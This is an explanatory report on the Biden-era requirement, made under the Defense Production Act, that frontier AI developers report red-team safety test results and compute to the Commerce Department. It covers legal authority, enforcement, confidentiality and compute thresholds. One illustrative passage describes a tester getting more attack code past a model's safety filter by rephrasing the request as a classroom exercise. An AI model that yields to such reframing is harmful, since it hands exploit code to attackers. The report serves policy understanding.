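# Compelling AI companies to report safety test results to the US government under the Defense Production Act

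## What was the reporting requirement, and where did it come from?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed federal agencies on artificial intelligence. In section 4.2, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government on what they were training or planned to train, how they protected it, and how their models had performed in safety tests. To compel those reports, Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the President direct private industry for national defense.

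The arrangement lasted less than fifteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that surveys industries for defense purposes, sent selected AI companies one mandatory questionnaire in January 2024. In September of that year, it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and BIS never finalized the rule. As of October 2026, federal testing of AI models relies on voluntary agreements with companies. The DPA is still in force, though, and whether a president could use it to impose such a requirement again remains unresolved.

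### Frontier developers and red-team tests

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training a model means running a vast number of arithmetic operations over text, images or other data, usually on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The total number of operations is the model's training compute. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's consent, which is why the order covered theft as well as testing.

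Biden's order targeted "dual-use foundation models": roughly, large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), the order itself, gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception. Nobody can measure these abilities before a model exists, so the order used training compute as a proxy, with a default threshold of 10^26 operations for most models.

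Developers look for dangerous abilities by red-team testing, named after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. The White House defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, usually by dedicated teams that adopt an adversary's methods. The testers try to get the model to do what it should not do and record how far they got.

Suppose, for example, that a red team gives a model fifty programs, each with a security hole the team already knows about, and asks for attack code. The model writes working code for twelve. When the team switches on the safety filter that customers will get, the number drops to two. A tester then raises it to nine by rephrasing the request as a classroom exercise. The red-team result consists of these three numbers, the transcripts behind them, and a note on what the company changed afterwards. Unlike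 the pass or fail of a car inspection, this result needs some interpretation, because a low number may mean that the model lacks the ability or only that the testers gave up too soon.

Normally, only the company can produce such numbers before release. Customers and government officials with ordinary accounts can use the finished model only with its filters on. A thief who stole the weights would have the unfiltered model, so the order counted a model as dual-use even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse. Companies also have reasons to keep the details private, since bad results hurt business and a full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would be dangerous to publish. The government knows things about hostile states and terrorist groups that a company does not, and it has to defend the hospitals, power grids and networks that an attacker would target.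 The case for confidential reporting is that it lets an agency combine the company's knowledge of what the model can do with the government's knowledge of who might use it.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. The original Act had seven titles, among them powers to requisition property, to control wages and prices and to settle labor disputes. Four titles have since lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), written by the research staff of Congress, describes the three that survive:

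- **Title I** lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, where national defense calls for it.
- **Title III** lets the President pay for more capacity, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to producers of critical goods.
- **Title VII** holds the definitions and a mixed bag of other powers, including voluntary agreements between government and industry. It also contains section 705, under which the President can obtain information from private companies.

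Most uses of the Act involve making and buying physical goods. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the government used it to prioritize vaccine-related contracts, so suppliers with full order books had to serve vaccine makers first. "Defense" has a broad meaning in the statute, and both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration invoked the Act against the virus. The Act also still has more conventional military uses. In June 2026, Trump turned to Title VII's voluntary agreements to address bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

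Section 4.2 of Biden's order demanded information from companies, rather than requiring them to manufacture anything or sell anything to the government. It cited the DPA without naming a title, so outside analysts had to work out which one he meant. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), published six weeks after the order, gives Title VII as the "most likely" source. Observers at the time disagreed about how unusual it was to use the DPA this way. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* presents the DPA as a law that presidents have "routinely used" to oversee companies for national security, while a commentator quoted by the Congressional Research Service called its appearance in an AI order a "surprising move", since presidents typically use it in emergencies. Presidents do invoke the Act often,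 but a standing demand for safety test results from software developers is very different from using it for vaccines and missiles.

Congress has also never made the whole Act permanent. It has had an expiry clause from the beginning, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains, and only a few provisions are exempt. The rest now expire on 11 December 2026. A one-sentence amendment in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date from 30 September. The amendment was part of a stopgap spending bill that became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On 29 October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still gave 11 December as the stopgap law's end date.

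### What an executive order can do to a company

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch. The President can use one to tell agencies what to work on and how to use the powers they already have, but any new power over private companies has to come from the Constitution or a statute.

The leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, dates from the Korean War, as does the DPA. In 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike that he thought would leave the army in Korea short of weapons. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him the power to seize the mills.

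Biden's order opens by claiming authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", as executive orders usually do. That was enough for most of the order, which directs federal officials and agencies. For example, it tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, to write testing guidelines, and the Secretary of Homeland Security to study the risk of AI-assisted weapons. Section 4.2 seeks reports from private companies, so there the order cites particular statutes. Biden invoked the DPA to require reports from AI developers. He invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on foreign threats and economic emergencies, for a separate plan to have cloud computing companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

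Even then, Biden's order applied to the companies only indirectly, by saying that the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the reports, within 90 days. The requirement depended on three steps: Congress had given the President a power, the President delegated it to the Secretary, and the Secretary had to use it on a particular company. A developer did not have to report anything until BIS sent it a demand. The main legal dispute about the scheme is whether the power from Congress was weaker than Biden's lawyers thought, which would weaken the later steps too. The delegation to the Secretary was also vulnerable, since a president can revoke a predecessor's order at will.

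### From voluntary promises to a duty

The reporting duty grew out of promises that the companies had already made. In July 2023 the White House announced a set of voluntary commitments from seven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In Roll Call's summary, they pledged to develop the technology in a "safe, secure, and transparent" way. More concretely, the companies said that they would:

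- have their models red-teamed before release, by their own staff and by outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect unreleased model weights against theft;
- work on ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish accounts of what their models could and could not do.

There was no penalty for breaking these promises, and each company could decide how much to share, when, and in what form. The promises bound only the companies that made them. New developers did not have to join, and companies that had joined could withdraw.

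Roll Call describes the October order as codifying the commitments, which is true of some of them. The order made sharing information with the government compulsory, and required it "on an ongoing basis". Companies that had promised to protect their model weights and red-team their models now had to report how they protected the weights, who owned and possessed them, what the red-teaming found, and what they had done about the results. The duty applied to any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one, not just the seven signatories.

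Other July commitments remained voluntary, including the companies' pledge on marking AI-generated content. Biden asked for guidance on marking material that the federal government itself uses. The order also added two requirements that had no counterpart in the July commitments. Companies had to report training runs they were still planning, and anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

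The order required companies to disclose safety test results, not to run the tests. Roll Call reported that NIST would set the standard for the safety tests "that companies must undertake" before release, but the order's own wording is softer. NIST was to write guidelines "to enable" developers to run red-team tests, and once that guidance existed, companies had to report results based on it. Until then, they had to report whatever red-team testing they had conducted on a short list of subjects, including biological weapons and software attacks. Under that interim wording, a company that had run no such test had no result to report. Companies had promised in July to run tests, and the reporting requirement amounts to something like mandatory testing only if they keep that promise.

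Section 4.2 also did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a stronger framework, under which developers of generative AI such as ChatGPT would have had to register with a new oversight agency. The agency could have issued licenses and collected data on harmful incidents. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was holding briefings to prepare his colleagues for legislation, and aides thought a bill might appear by the end of the year. These plans needed Congress to act, so Biden settled for what he believed he could do under an existing statute.

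### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the reporting duty in section 4.2.
- **26 January 2024:** BIS sends a mandatory survey to selected AI companies, two days before the order's 90-day deadline.
- **11 September 2024:** BIS proposes a rule that would make the reports quarterly.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes the order, with the rule still unfinished.
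- **June 2026:** President Trump issues an order on voluntary testing of AI models.
- **11 December 2026:** Most of the DPA, including section 705, expires unless Congress extends it again.

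## How can the government force a company to hand over information?

Section 705 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the President to demand information from private companies once officials have met two conditions. Willfully refusing to comply is a crime, and so is willfully disclosing information that a company supplied in confidence.

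### Two grants of power

The original grant lets the President obtain information from "any person" when it is "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the DPA. The statute leaves that judgment to "his discretion", which is broad, but the information must still serve some purpose under the Act. Suppose the Air Force urgently needs radar parts and an official is considering a Title I order that would put the Air Force's contract first. The official could use section 705 to ask the manufacturer how many parts it can make each month and which customers are already waiting, but questions about the owner's divorce would serve no purpose under the Act.

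Congress added the second grant in December 2003. Under it, the President's power "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies". The studies must assess whether the US industrial base, meaning the country's producers and their suppliers, can support the national defense. Officials can use this authority to survey the condition of a whole industry without having a particular contract or loan in mind.

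The sentence may have changed less than it seems to. BIS and its predecessors had required companies to answer such surveys since the mid-1980s, according to the Federal Register notice (2015) containing BIS's survey rules. BIS says the 2003 amendment "made clear" a power the government already had, and the word "includes" supports that reading. BIS quoted both grants in 2024 as its authority for the AI reports. Lawyers disagree about whether either grant covers safety test results.

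The President may use these powers "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation applies to every company that fits its description, while a subpoena goes to a named recipient. "Otherwise" leaves room for BIS's usual tool, a questionnaire with a cover letter. By any of these routes, officials can:

- require a company to write reports and keep records;
- inspect its books, records, premises and property;
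- take sworn testimony from its staff.

Biden's order used only the first of these. It asked AI developers for information, reports and records, but did not call for inspecting their offices or taking sworn testimony from their engineers. Section 705 also gives companies some modest protections. A company can keep its original documents where they are if it supplies a certified copy, and a witness under subpoena can bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony.

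"Any person" covers more than businesses. The DPA's definition includes individuals, partnerships, associations and state and local governments, and BIS interprets it to include universities, charities, labor unions and federal agencies. Nonprofit status would therefore not exempt an AI laboratory.

### From the President to BIS

Federal departments send out questionnaires on the President's behalf. Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in March 2012, divides the President's DPA powers among them. Covington's law firm commentary *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls the order a "standing delegation framework", meaning that it settles in advance who may use which power, and nobody has to declare an emergency first.

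Section 104 of *Executive Order 13603* (2012) requires the Secretary of Commerce to analyze whether the industrial base can support the national defense. The Commerce Department then delegated its information-gathering power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had this power when Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Trump's revocation of that order ended the instruction to use the power on AI developers but left the underlying delegation in place. Trump amended Executive Order 13603 in March 2026, but only to let the Secretary of Energy exercise some powers over energy supplies that had belonged to Commerce. In July 2026, BIS was still telling companies on its website that section 705 required them to answer its surveys.

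BIS's procedures are in 15 CFR Part 702. The CFR, or Code of Federal Regulations, is the official collection of agencies' standing rules. BIS issued the procedures in July 2015, mostly to put existing practice in writing. Only two members of the public commented on the draft.

Under Part 702, a company that receives a survey must answer completely and on time. If BIS asks for specific figures and the company sends totals, BIS treats the response as noncompliant. The statutory duty to answer overrides nondisclosure agreements, so a cloud provider that had promised secrecy to an AI developer would still have to answer questions about that developer's computing.

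BIS can excuse some recipients, including those that:

- have no physical presence in the United States;
- have no connection with the technology under study;
- have been in business for less than a year, or closed more than a year ago;
- would find it impractical or unduly time-consuming to answer.

BIS decides whether to grant each exemption. It can also extend a deadline, usually by no more than two weeks, but the deadline is not paused while it considers the request. BIS meant to add the AI reports to these rules as a new section, 702.7. In July 2026, Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules.

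### What BIS has to settle before it asks

Section 705 tells the President to issue regulations that allow the power to be used only after two things have happened:

1. A "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry.
2. Officials have made sure that "no adequate and authoritative data are available from any Federal or other responsible agency".

The first condition stops BIS from demanding a company's files and deciding afterwards what to look for. The second spares companies from supplying the same information twice. Part 702 instructs BIS staff to follow both conditions and also requires the survey's scope and purpose to fit BIS's authority under the DPA.

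BIS reads the second condition as covering only existing data that is available to BIS, so it can demand information that another agency holds but cannot share. For example, the Census Bureau collects basic facts about a sample of companies, but the law prohibits it from releasing information about any one of them, so BIS may ask the companies again. The condition could matter more for AI because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. If CAISI already had a developer's full results and could share them with BIS, BIS would have trouble justifying a demand for the same results.

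These checks are mostly internal, because BIS staff decide whether BIS has met the conditions. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which is intended to limit the burden of federal forms, adds a check from outside BIS. It requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's staff, to review each survey before BIS sends it. Nobody can be punished for ignoring a form covered by the Act unless the form displays a valid OMB control number.

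Even this check is limited, because BIS has a general approval for its industry surveys, and a survey that fits within it doesn't need its own round of public notice and comment. BIS renews the approval every three years. It said in the Federal Register (2024) that it planned to collect the quarterly AI reports under the same approval.

### What happens if a company refuses

Part 702 and section 705 together lay out a series of steps:

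1. BIS sends the survey with a letter that gives a deadline.
2. If the answer is incomplete, BIS can return it and set a new date.
3. If the company still does not comply, BIS can issue a subpoena for the same information.
4. If the company defies the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court for an order. Any district will do where the company is found, resides or does business.
5. If the company disobeys the order, the court can punish it for contempt.

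Section 706 lets the government go to court without first issuing a subpoena. It can seek an injunction against anyone who has violated the DPA or is about to, and if it shows a violation, the statute directs the court to grant an order. Under either Section 705 or 706, BIS needs the Justice Department's cooperation because the Attorney General controls all litigation under the Act.

Refusal can also lead to prosecution. A person who "willfully" fails to do what section 705 requires faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. Because the failure must be willful, a company that misses a question through an honest mistake has not committed this crime. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000.

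A $10,000 fine is too small to deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The other sanctions are more serious, because executives can go to prison and section 705 sets no limit on the penalty for contempt. Large companies with government customers also have reasons to avoid a public fight with the Commerce Department. The penalties probably work best on a company that accepts the demand as lawful but is reluctant to comply. A company that thinks the demand goes beyond what the statute allows might prefer to wait for the subpoena and argue its case before a judge.

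If the DPA expired, the government could still sue or prosecute under section 706 over earlier violations. According to its text, the power in section 705 also lasts for two years after the Act ceases to have effect, although the U.S. Code marks the section as subject to the Act's general expiry clause.

### Who can see the answers

Section 705(d) protects information if the President deems it confidential or the company that supplies it asks for confidential treatment. BIS deems every survey response confidential, so companies get the protection without asking. An official who willfully discloses the information faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to provide it.

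The one exception is that the President can lift the protection after determining that withholding the information is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Executive Order 13603 delegated this decision to the Secretary of Commerce, among others, and the Secretary passed it to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. Section 705 does not require the Under Secretary to get the company's consent, notify it or go to court. But because the test concerns national defense, an official who wanted to warn the public about a dangerous model would have to explain why withholding the information harmed the national defense.

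BIS wrote its definition of "confidential" to keep such information separate from classified information, which has its own system of rules. A red-team transcript that described how to make a pathogen more dangerous would therefore be confidential as soon as it reached BIS, but somebody would have to decide separately whether to classify it.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Section 705(d) doesn't mention FOIA, but BIS has told companies that their answers are exempt. FOIA exempts confidential business information and records that another statute protects. Journalists or researchers who asked for a developer's test results would therefore probably be refused, although they could challenge the refusal in court.

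BIS shares survey information with other government agencies. In one survey, it promised companies only that it would not give their information to any "non-government entity", except in aggregate form. The history of section 705 offers some support for this practice. In 1953 Congress added a stricter paragraph for records of the Office of Price Stabilization, which controlled prices during the Korean War. That paragraph banned disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency". Congress repealed it in 1992, and the general rule that remains does not expressly ban disclosure to other agencies.

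The same history is less helpful to congressional committees, because the 1953 paragraph made an express exception for Congress and the current text has none. A committee could argue that receiving a report in private is not "disclosure" as Congress meant it, and BIS could answer that the statute's only exception does not cover Congress. The text leaves room for either view. A committee could avoid the problem by asking the company directly, because section 705(d) covers information that the government has obtained, and the company remains free to share its own records.

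### The 2011 telecom survey

BIS had used section 705 to ask technology companies about security before the AI survey. In 2011 it required telecom companies to describe the equipment in their networks, because officials feared that foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, might have built in ways to spy on the traffic.

The request came from the Defense Department, whose information and weapons systems depend partly on commercial networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then justified the survey to the Office of Management and Budget in its *Supporting Statement*. BIS said it wanted to learn how often companies replaced their equipment, how they bought and maintained it, and what threatened the networks' reliability and integrity. It also said the information was not available elsewhere. BIS planned to survey about 900 companies once, and estimated that each would need 14 hours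 to respond.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 55-page questionnaire, *National Security Assessment*, opened with a warning that the law required a response, and it mentioned the $10,000 fine and the possible year in prison. According to Bloomberg's *Obama Invokes Cold-War Security Powers to Unmask Chinese Telecom Spyware*, BIS distributed it in April 2011, with answers due by 10 June. Companies had to identify who made their equipment, down to individual types of component. They also had to report any "unauthorized electronic hardware" they had found, explain how they tested software updates, and name the manufacturers that offered the steepest discounts.

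The companies objected. Two days before the deadline, the trade groups CTIA and U.S. Telecom wrote to the Secretary of Commerce that they were "deeply concerned" about how the government would use and share the data. They also complained that compelling answers under the DPA broke with a tradition of voluntary cooperation on national security. An unnamed former official told Bloomberg that several companies were worried specifically because they had learned that in 2006 Chinese hackers broke into the Commerce unit now running the survey. The official said that the department refused the companies' request for specific data-protection protocols. BIS extended the deadline.

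Eventually, 89 network operators provided information. The response rate is unclear because BIS may have sent the survey to far fewer than the 900 companies it had planned. James Lewis, a security expert at a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that it went to "dozens". Bloomberg did not report any subpoena or prosecution.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told the Office of Management and Budget that it would publish a report based on aggregated data in August 2011. The summary it later posted, also titled *National Security Assessment*, describes the study's goals and methods but contains no findings. Only authorized personnel at the Defense Department and designated agencies may read the full report. Outsiders can tell that the survey got sensitive information from reluctant companies, but they can't check whether the answers were accurate, whether anyone found spyware,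 or what the government did about it.

### How the AI reports compared

The January 2024 AI survey looked much like earlier surveys. The September 2024 proposal kept the same legal basis and confidentiality rule but would have changed how the system worked.

The biggest change was that companies would have to keep reporting. BIS had called its surveys "one-time exercises" in its 2015 Federal Register notice, but it wanted the quarterly AI reports for an "ongoing assessment" of the industry. Section 705 gives the President power to "require such reports" without limiting how often, so the text gave BIS some support for the change. But quarterly reports let officials watch particular companies over time, which is closer to supervision than surveying an industry once.

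The proposal would also have required companies to report without being asked. In an ordinary survey, a company can wait for BIS's letter. Under the proposed rule, a developer would have had to recognize that its training plans met the government's criteria and then notify BIS.

Ordinary surveys can also reach hundreds of firms, including suppliers several steps removed from the final product, whereas BIS estimated that no more than fifteen companies would meet the AI criteria. It estimated that all the reports together would take 5,000 hours a year. That would average about 333 hours per company if all fifteen reported, compared with 14 hours for a telecom company in 2011.

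The AI reports also differed from most BIS surveys in that they were to cover the harm a product might do, including what red teams had learned about its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Most BIS surveys cover employment, finances, production, suppliers and research, to find out what an industry can make and whether it will survive. Before 2011 BIS had studied subjects such as machine tools, microelectronics and the US space industry in this way.

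This had some precedent, since the telecom survey had already included questions about counterfeit parts and suspicious hardware. But the telecom questions were about whether the government and the public could rely on the networks, while some of the AI questions were about what a terrorist or a hostile state could do with a model that worked perfectly. BIS tied these questions to the industrial base by arguing that defense manufacturers would need safe and reliable models, and that the government had to prepare those manufacturers for enemies who used AI.

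Confidentiality would also have been harder to maintain. BIS usually protects companies in its publications by combining their answers, which works when hundreds respond. With fifteen or fewer, readers who know the industry could often guess which developer a figure came from. A central store of red-team results would also be an attractive target for the kind of hackers the telecom companies had worried about. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" in its 2024 Federal Register proposal and asked the public how to collect and store it.

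## Which models and computing clusters triggered the duty?

Executive Order 14110 sorted companies by counting computer operations. In section 4.2(b), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that would bring a model or a computing cluster under the reporting duty, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the White House order set three interim triggers:

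- **General models:** more than 10^26 operations of training compute.
- **Biological models:** more than 10^23 operations, if the developer trained the model mainly on biological sequence data, such as the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins.
- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, on machines in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

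The triggers for models are based on the total computation used in training, while the cluster trigger is based on maximum computing speed. The cluster trigger also has a network condition because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results. A million office computers on ordinary internet connections might have enough computing power, but they couldn't easily train a frontier model together.

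### What the proposed rule changed

In September 2024, BIS published a proposal in the Federal Register that kept the order's two main numbers but changed much of the wording around them. The following table compares the order with the proposal.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Over 10^26 operations to train the model | Over 10^26 operations in a "training run" |
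| Biological models | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

The faster network requirement would have excluded some clusters with slower links. Dropping the single-data-center condition would have widened coverage, because a developer that joined several buildings with fast enough links would have had to count them together. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, both leading models, across more than one cluster.

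AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, which a company could count as one operation or two. The BIS proposal counts it as two. A developer that counted it as one would report half the total, so a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would appear to fall below the reporting threshold.

The proposal applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It would have covered a US company even if it trained its model in Malaysia, but not a Chinese developer with no US presence.

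### What counts as a training run

The order's trigger covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposed rule's trigger applies to the training run. BIS defined "training or training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and said that this includes pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text or other data. Fine-tuning covers the later stages that shape the model's behavior, including reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

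BIS did not say whether a company should add the stages of training together. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and then 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the order's threshold. Under the proposed rule, the developer could argue that these were two separate runs, each below the threshold. BIS could answer that "any process" is broad enough to cover the whole sequence, but a final rule would have needed to say so. The proposal also doesn't mention the compute a developer uses to have one model write training data for another. A recital in the European Union's AI Act expressly counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward a model's total compute.

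### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

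A model with one trillion parameters (10^12) and 16.7 trillion training tokens (1.67 × 10^13) therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or almost exactly 10^26. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters go into the formula.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its Llama 3.1-405B model, a little over a third of the reporting threshold.

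In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. They assumed that a developer could rent an Nvidia H100, then the standard chip for training large models, for $1.80 an hour, a price they called optimistic. Their estimate excludes staff and experiments before the final run. At the same prices, the 10^23 operations of the biological trigger would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

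### How big is a cluster at the line?

At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs are much slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of the maximum, the same job takes 29 days. The two thresholds are therefore roughly matched, since a cluster that just meets the computing threshold can train a model that just meets the model threshold in about a month.

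The number of chips this takes depends on what BIS meant by a "theoretical maximum". Nvidia advertises its H100 at roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, but that figure is for calculations that use sparsity. This feature lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero when a model's parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern. Developers rarely use it to train large models. Without it, the rating is half as high, about 10^15.

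The often-quoted figure of 50,000 H100 chips for a cluster at the threshold is based on the chip's higher rating, which assumes sparsity. The proposed rule specified capacity without sparsity, and at that "dense" rating the figure is about 100,000 chips. A company would need about 320,000 of the older Nvidia A100 chips, which Heim and Koessler rate at 312 trillion operations per second.

Neither the order nor the proposal specified a number format, though, and the H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A company that trained in 8-bit could therefore reach 10^20 dense operations per second with about 50,000 chips. BIS would have had to specify the format, or two companies with identical machines could have reached different conclusions about whether to report.

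### A trigger based on compute and a definition based on danger

Under the order's full definition, which BIS copied into the proposed rule, a dual-use foundation model has five features:

- its training data is broad;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data rather than from labels that people have written;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
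- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it shows, or could easily be modified to show, "high levels of performance" at tasks that create a "serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health and safety.

The last of these makes a model "dual-use" and concerns what the model can do, whereas the triggers measure only what went into it. A model can therefore pass the compute threshold without meeting the definition, and one far below the threshold can still meet it.

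A video-generation model, for example, could take more than 10^26 operations to train and still not help anyone build a weapon. The proposed rule would have required its developer to notify BIS anyway, because the duty applied to "any AI model training run" above that threshold. The definition became relevant only afterwards, when BIS sent its questions. Conversely, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might be very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It would meet the definition, but its developer would not have had to notify BIS.

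Biological models fit the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model worst. Training a model with seven billion parameters on 2.4 trillion units of DNA sequence would take about 10^23 operations. Such a model could exceed the order's computing threshold for biological models but have too few parameters, and probably too narrow a use, to meet the definition. The order doesn't resolve this conflict. BIS may have had the problem in mind when it moved biological models to a separate survey, but it gave no reason for the move and no date for the survey.

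Biden's drafters had practical reasons for accepting the mismatch. The order required companies to report training they were still planning, before anyone could test the model. The definition described the models that worried the government, but "high levels of performance" and "serious risk" have no agreed measure, so two honest companies could disagree about whether it covered the same model. The compute threshold gave companies a number to check, and in effect it determined who had to report to BIS.

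### Who was over the line in 2024

BIS estimated that the duty would apply to no more than fifteen companies. The number could be as low as zero because, BIS said, the lowest compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". BIS cited a survey by Epoch AI, which counted 81 models above 10^23 operations in 2024. A threshold of 10^23 for every kind of model would have covered dozens of them, almost half with weights that anyone could download.

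No publicly known model seems to have passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model in its data to pass that threshold. xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. The trigger may still have had an effect, because the order also covered planned and ongoing training, and xAI must have planned Grok-3 well before its release.

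The cluster trigger became relevant slightly earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips on 2 September 2024, nine days before BIS published its proposal. The words "without sparsity" would have determined whether some other clusters were covered. Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona had the equivalent of about 58,000 H100s in January 2025. In 16-bit format, that is above the threshold on the chips' sparse rating but below it on their dense rating.

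### Who would be over the line now

If the same thresholds applied today, the largest sites would exceed them many times over. The following table uses Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026. The last column shows how long each site would take to perform 10^26 operations if all its chips worked on a single training run at 40 percent of their dense 16-bit rating.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 |
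|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,475,000 | 2.0 days |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 2.8 days |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 3.5 days |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 3.8 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 3.8 days |

These are sites, not clusters as the order defines them. Epoch counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them, and owners often split a site among several users and jobs. The estimates are approximate because Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says its estimates of a site's computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. An error of that size would still leave all five sites above the order's threshold.

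Smaller sites would qualify too. In Epoch AI's site-by-site data, about twenty sites had the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s by the end of May 2026, all but two of them in the United States. Eight companies owned all of the US sites: Amazon, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI. BIS's upper estimate of fifteen companies therefore still looks reasonable for clusters, even though the largest site has grown more than tenfold since 2024. The number of companies would be higher if developers also had to report clusters they rent. The order covered anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster, but left unclear whether OpenAI, for instance, possesses the machines it uses at Oracle's site in Abilene.

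Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so it is harder to say which models would exceed the threshold. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, several newer models have probably used more compute than Grok 4, though no one outside the companies can show it.

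Epoch AI's list of individual models, which stops around the middle of 2025, illustrates the difficulty. Only two models on it have an estimate above 10^26:

- **Grok-3**, at 4.6 × 10^26, which Epoch calls a high-precision estimate because xAI and Musk had said a fair amount about the hardware and the training time.
- **Claude Opus 4**, from Anthropic, at 1.5 × 10^26, which Epoch labels speculative. It gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of the line.

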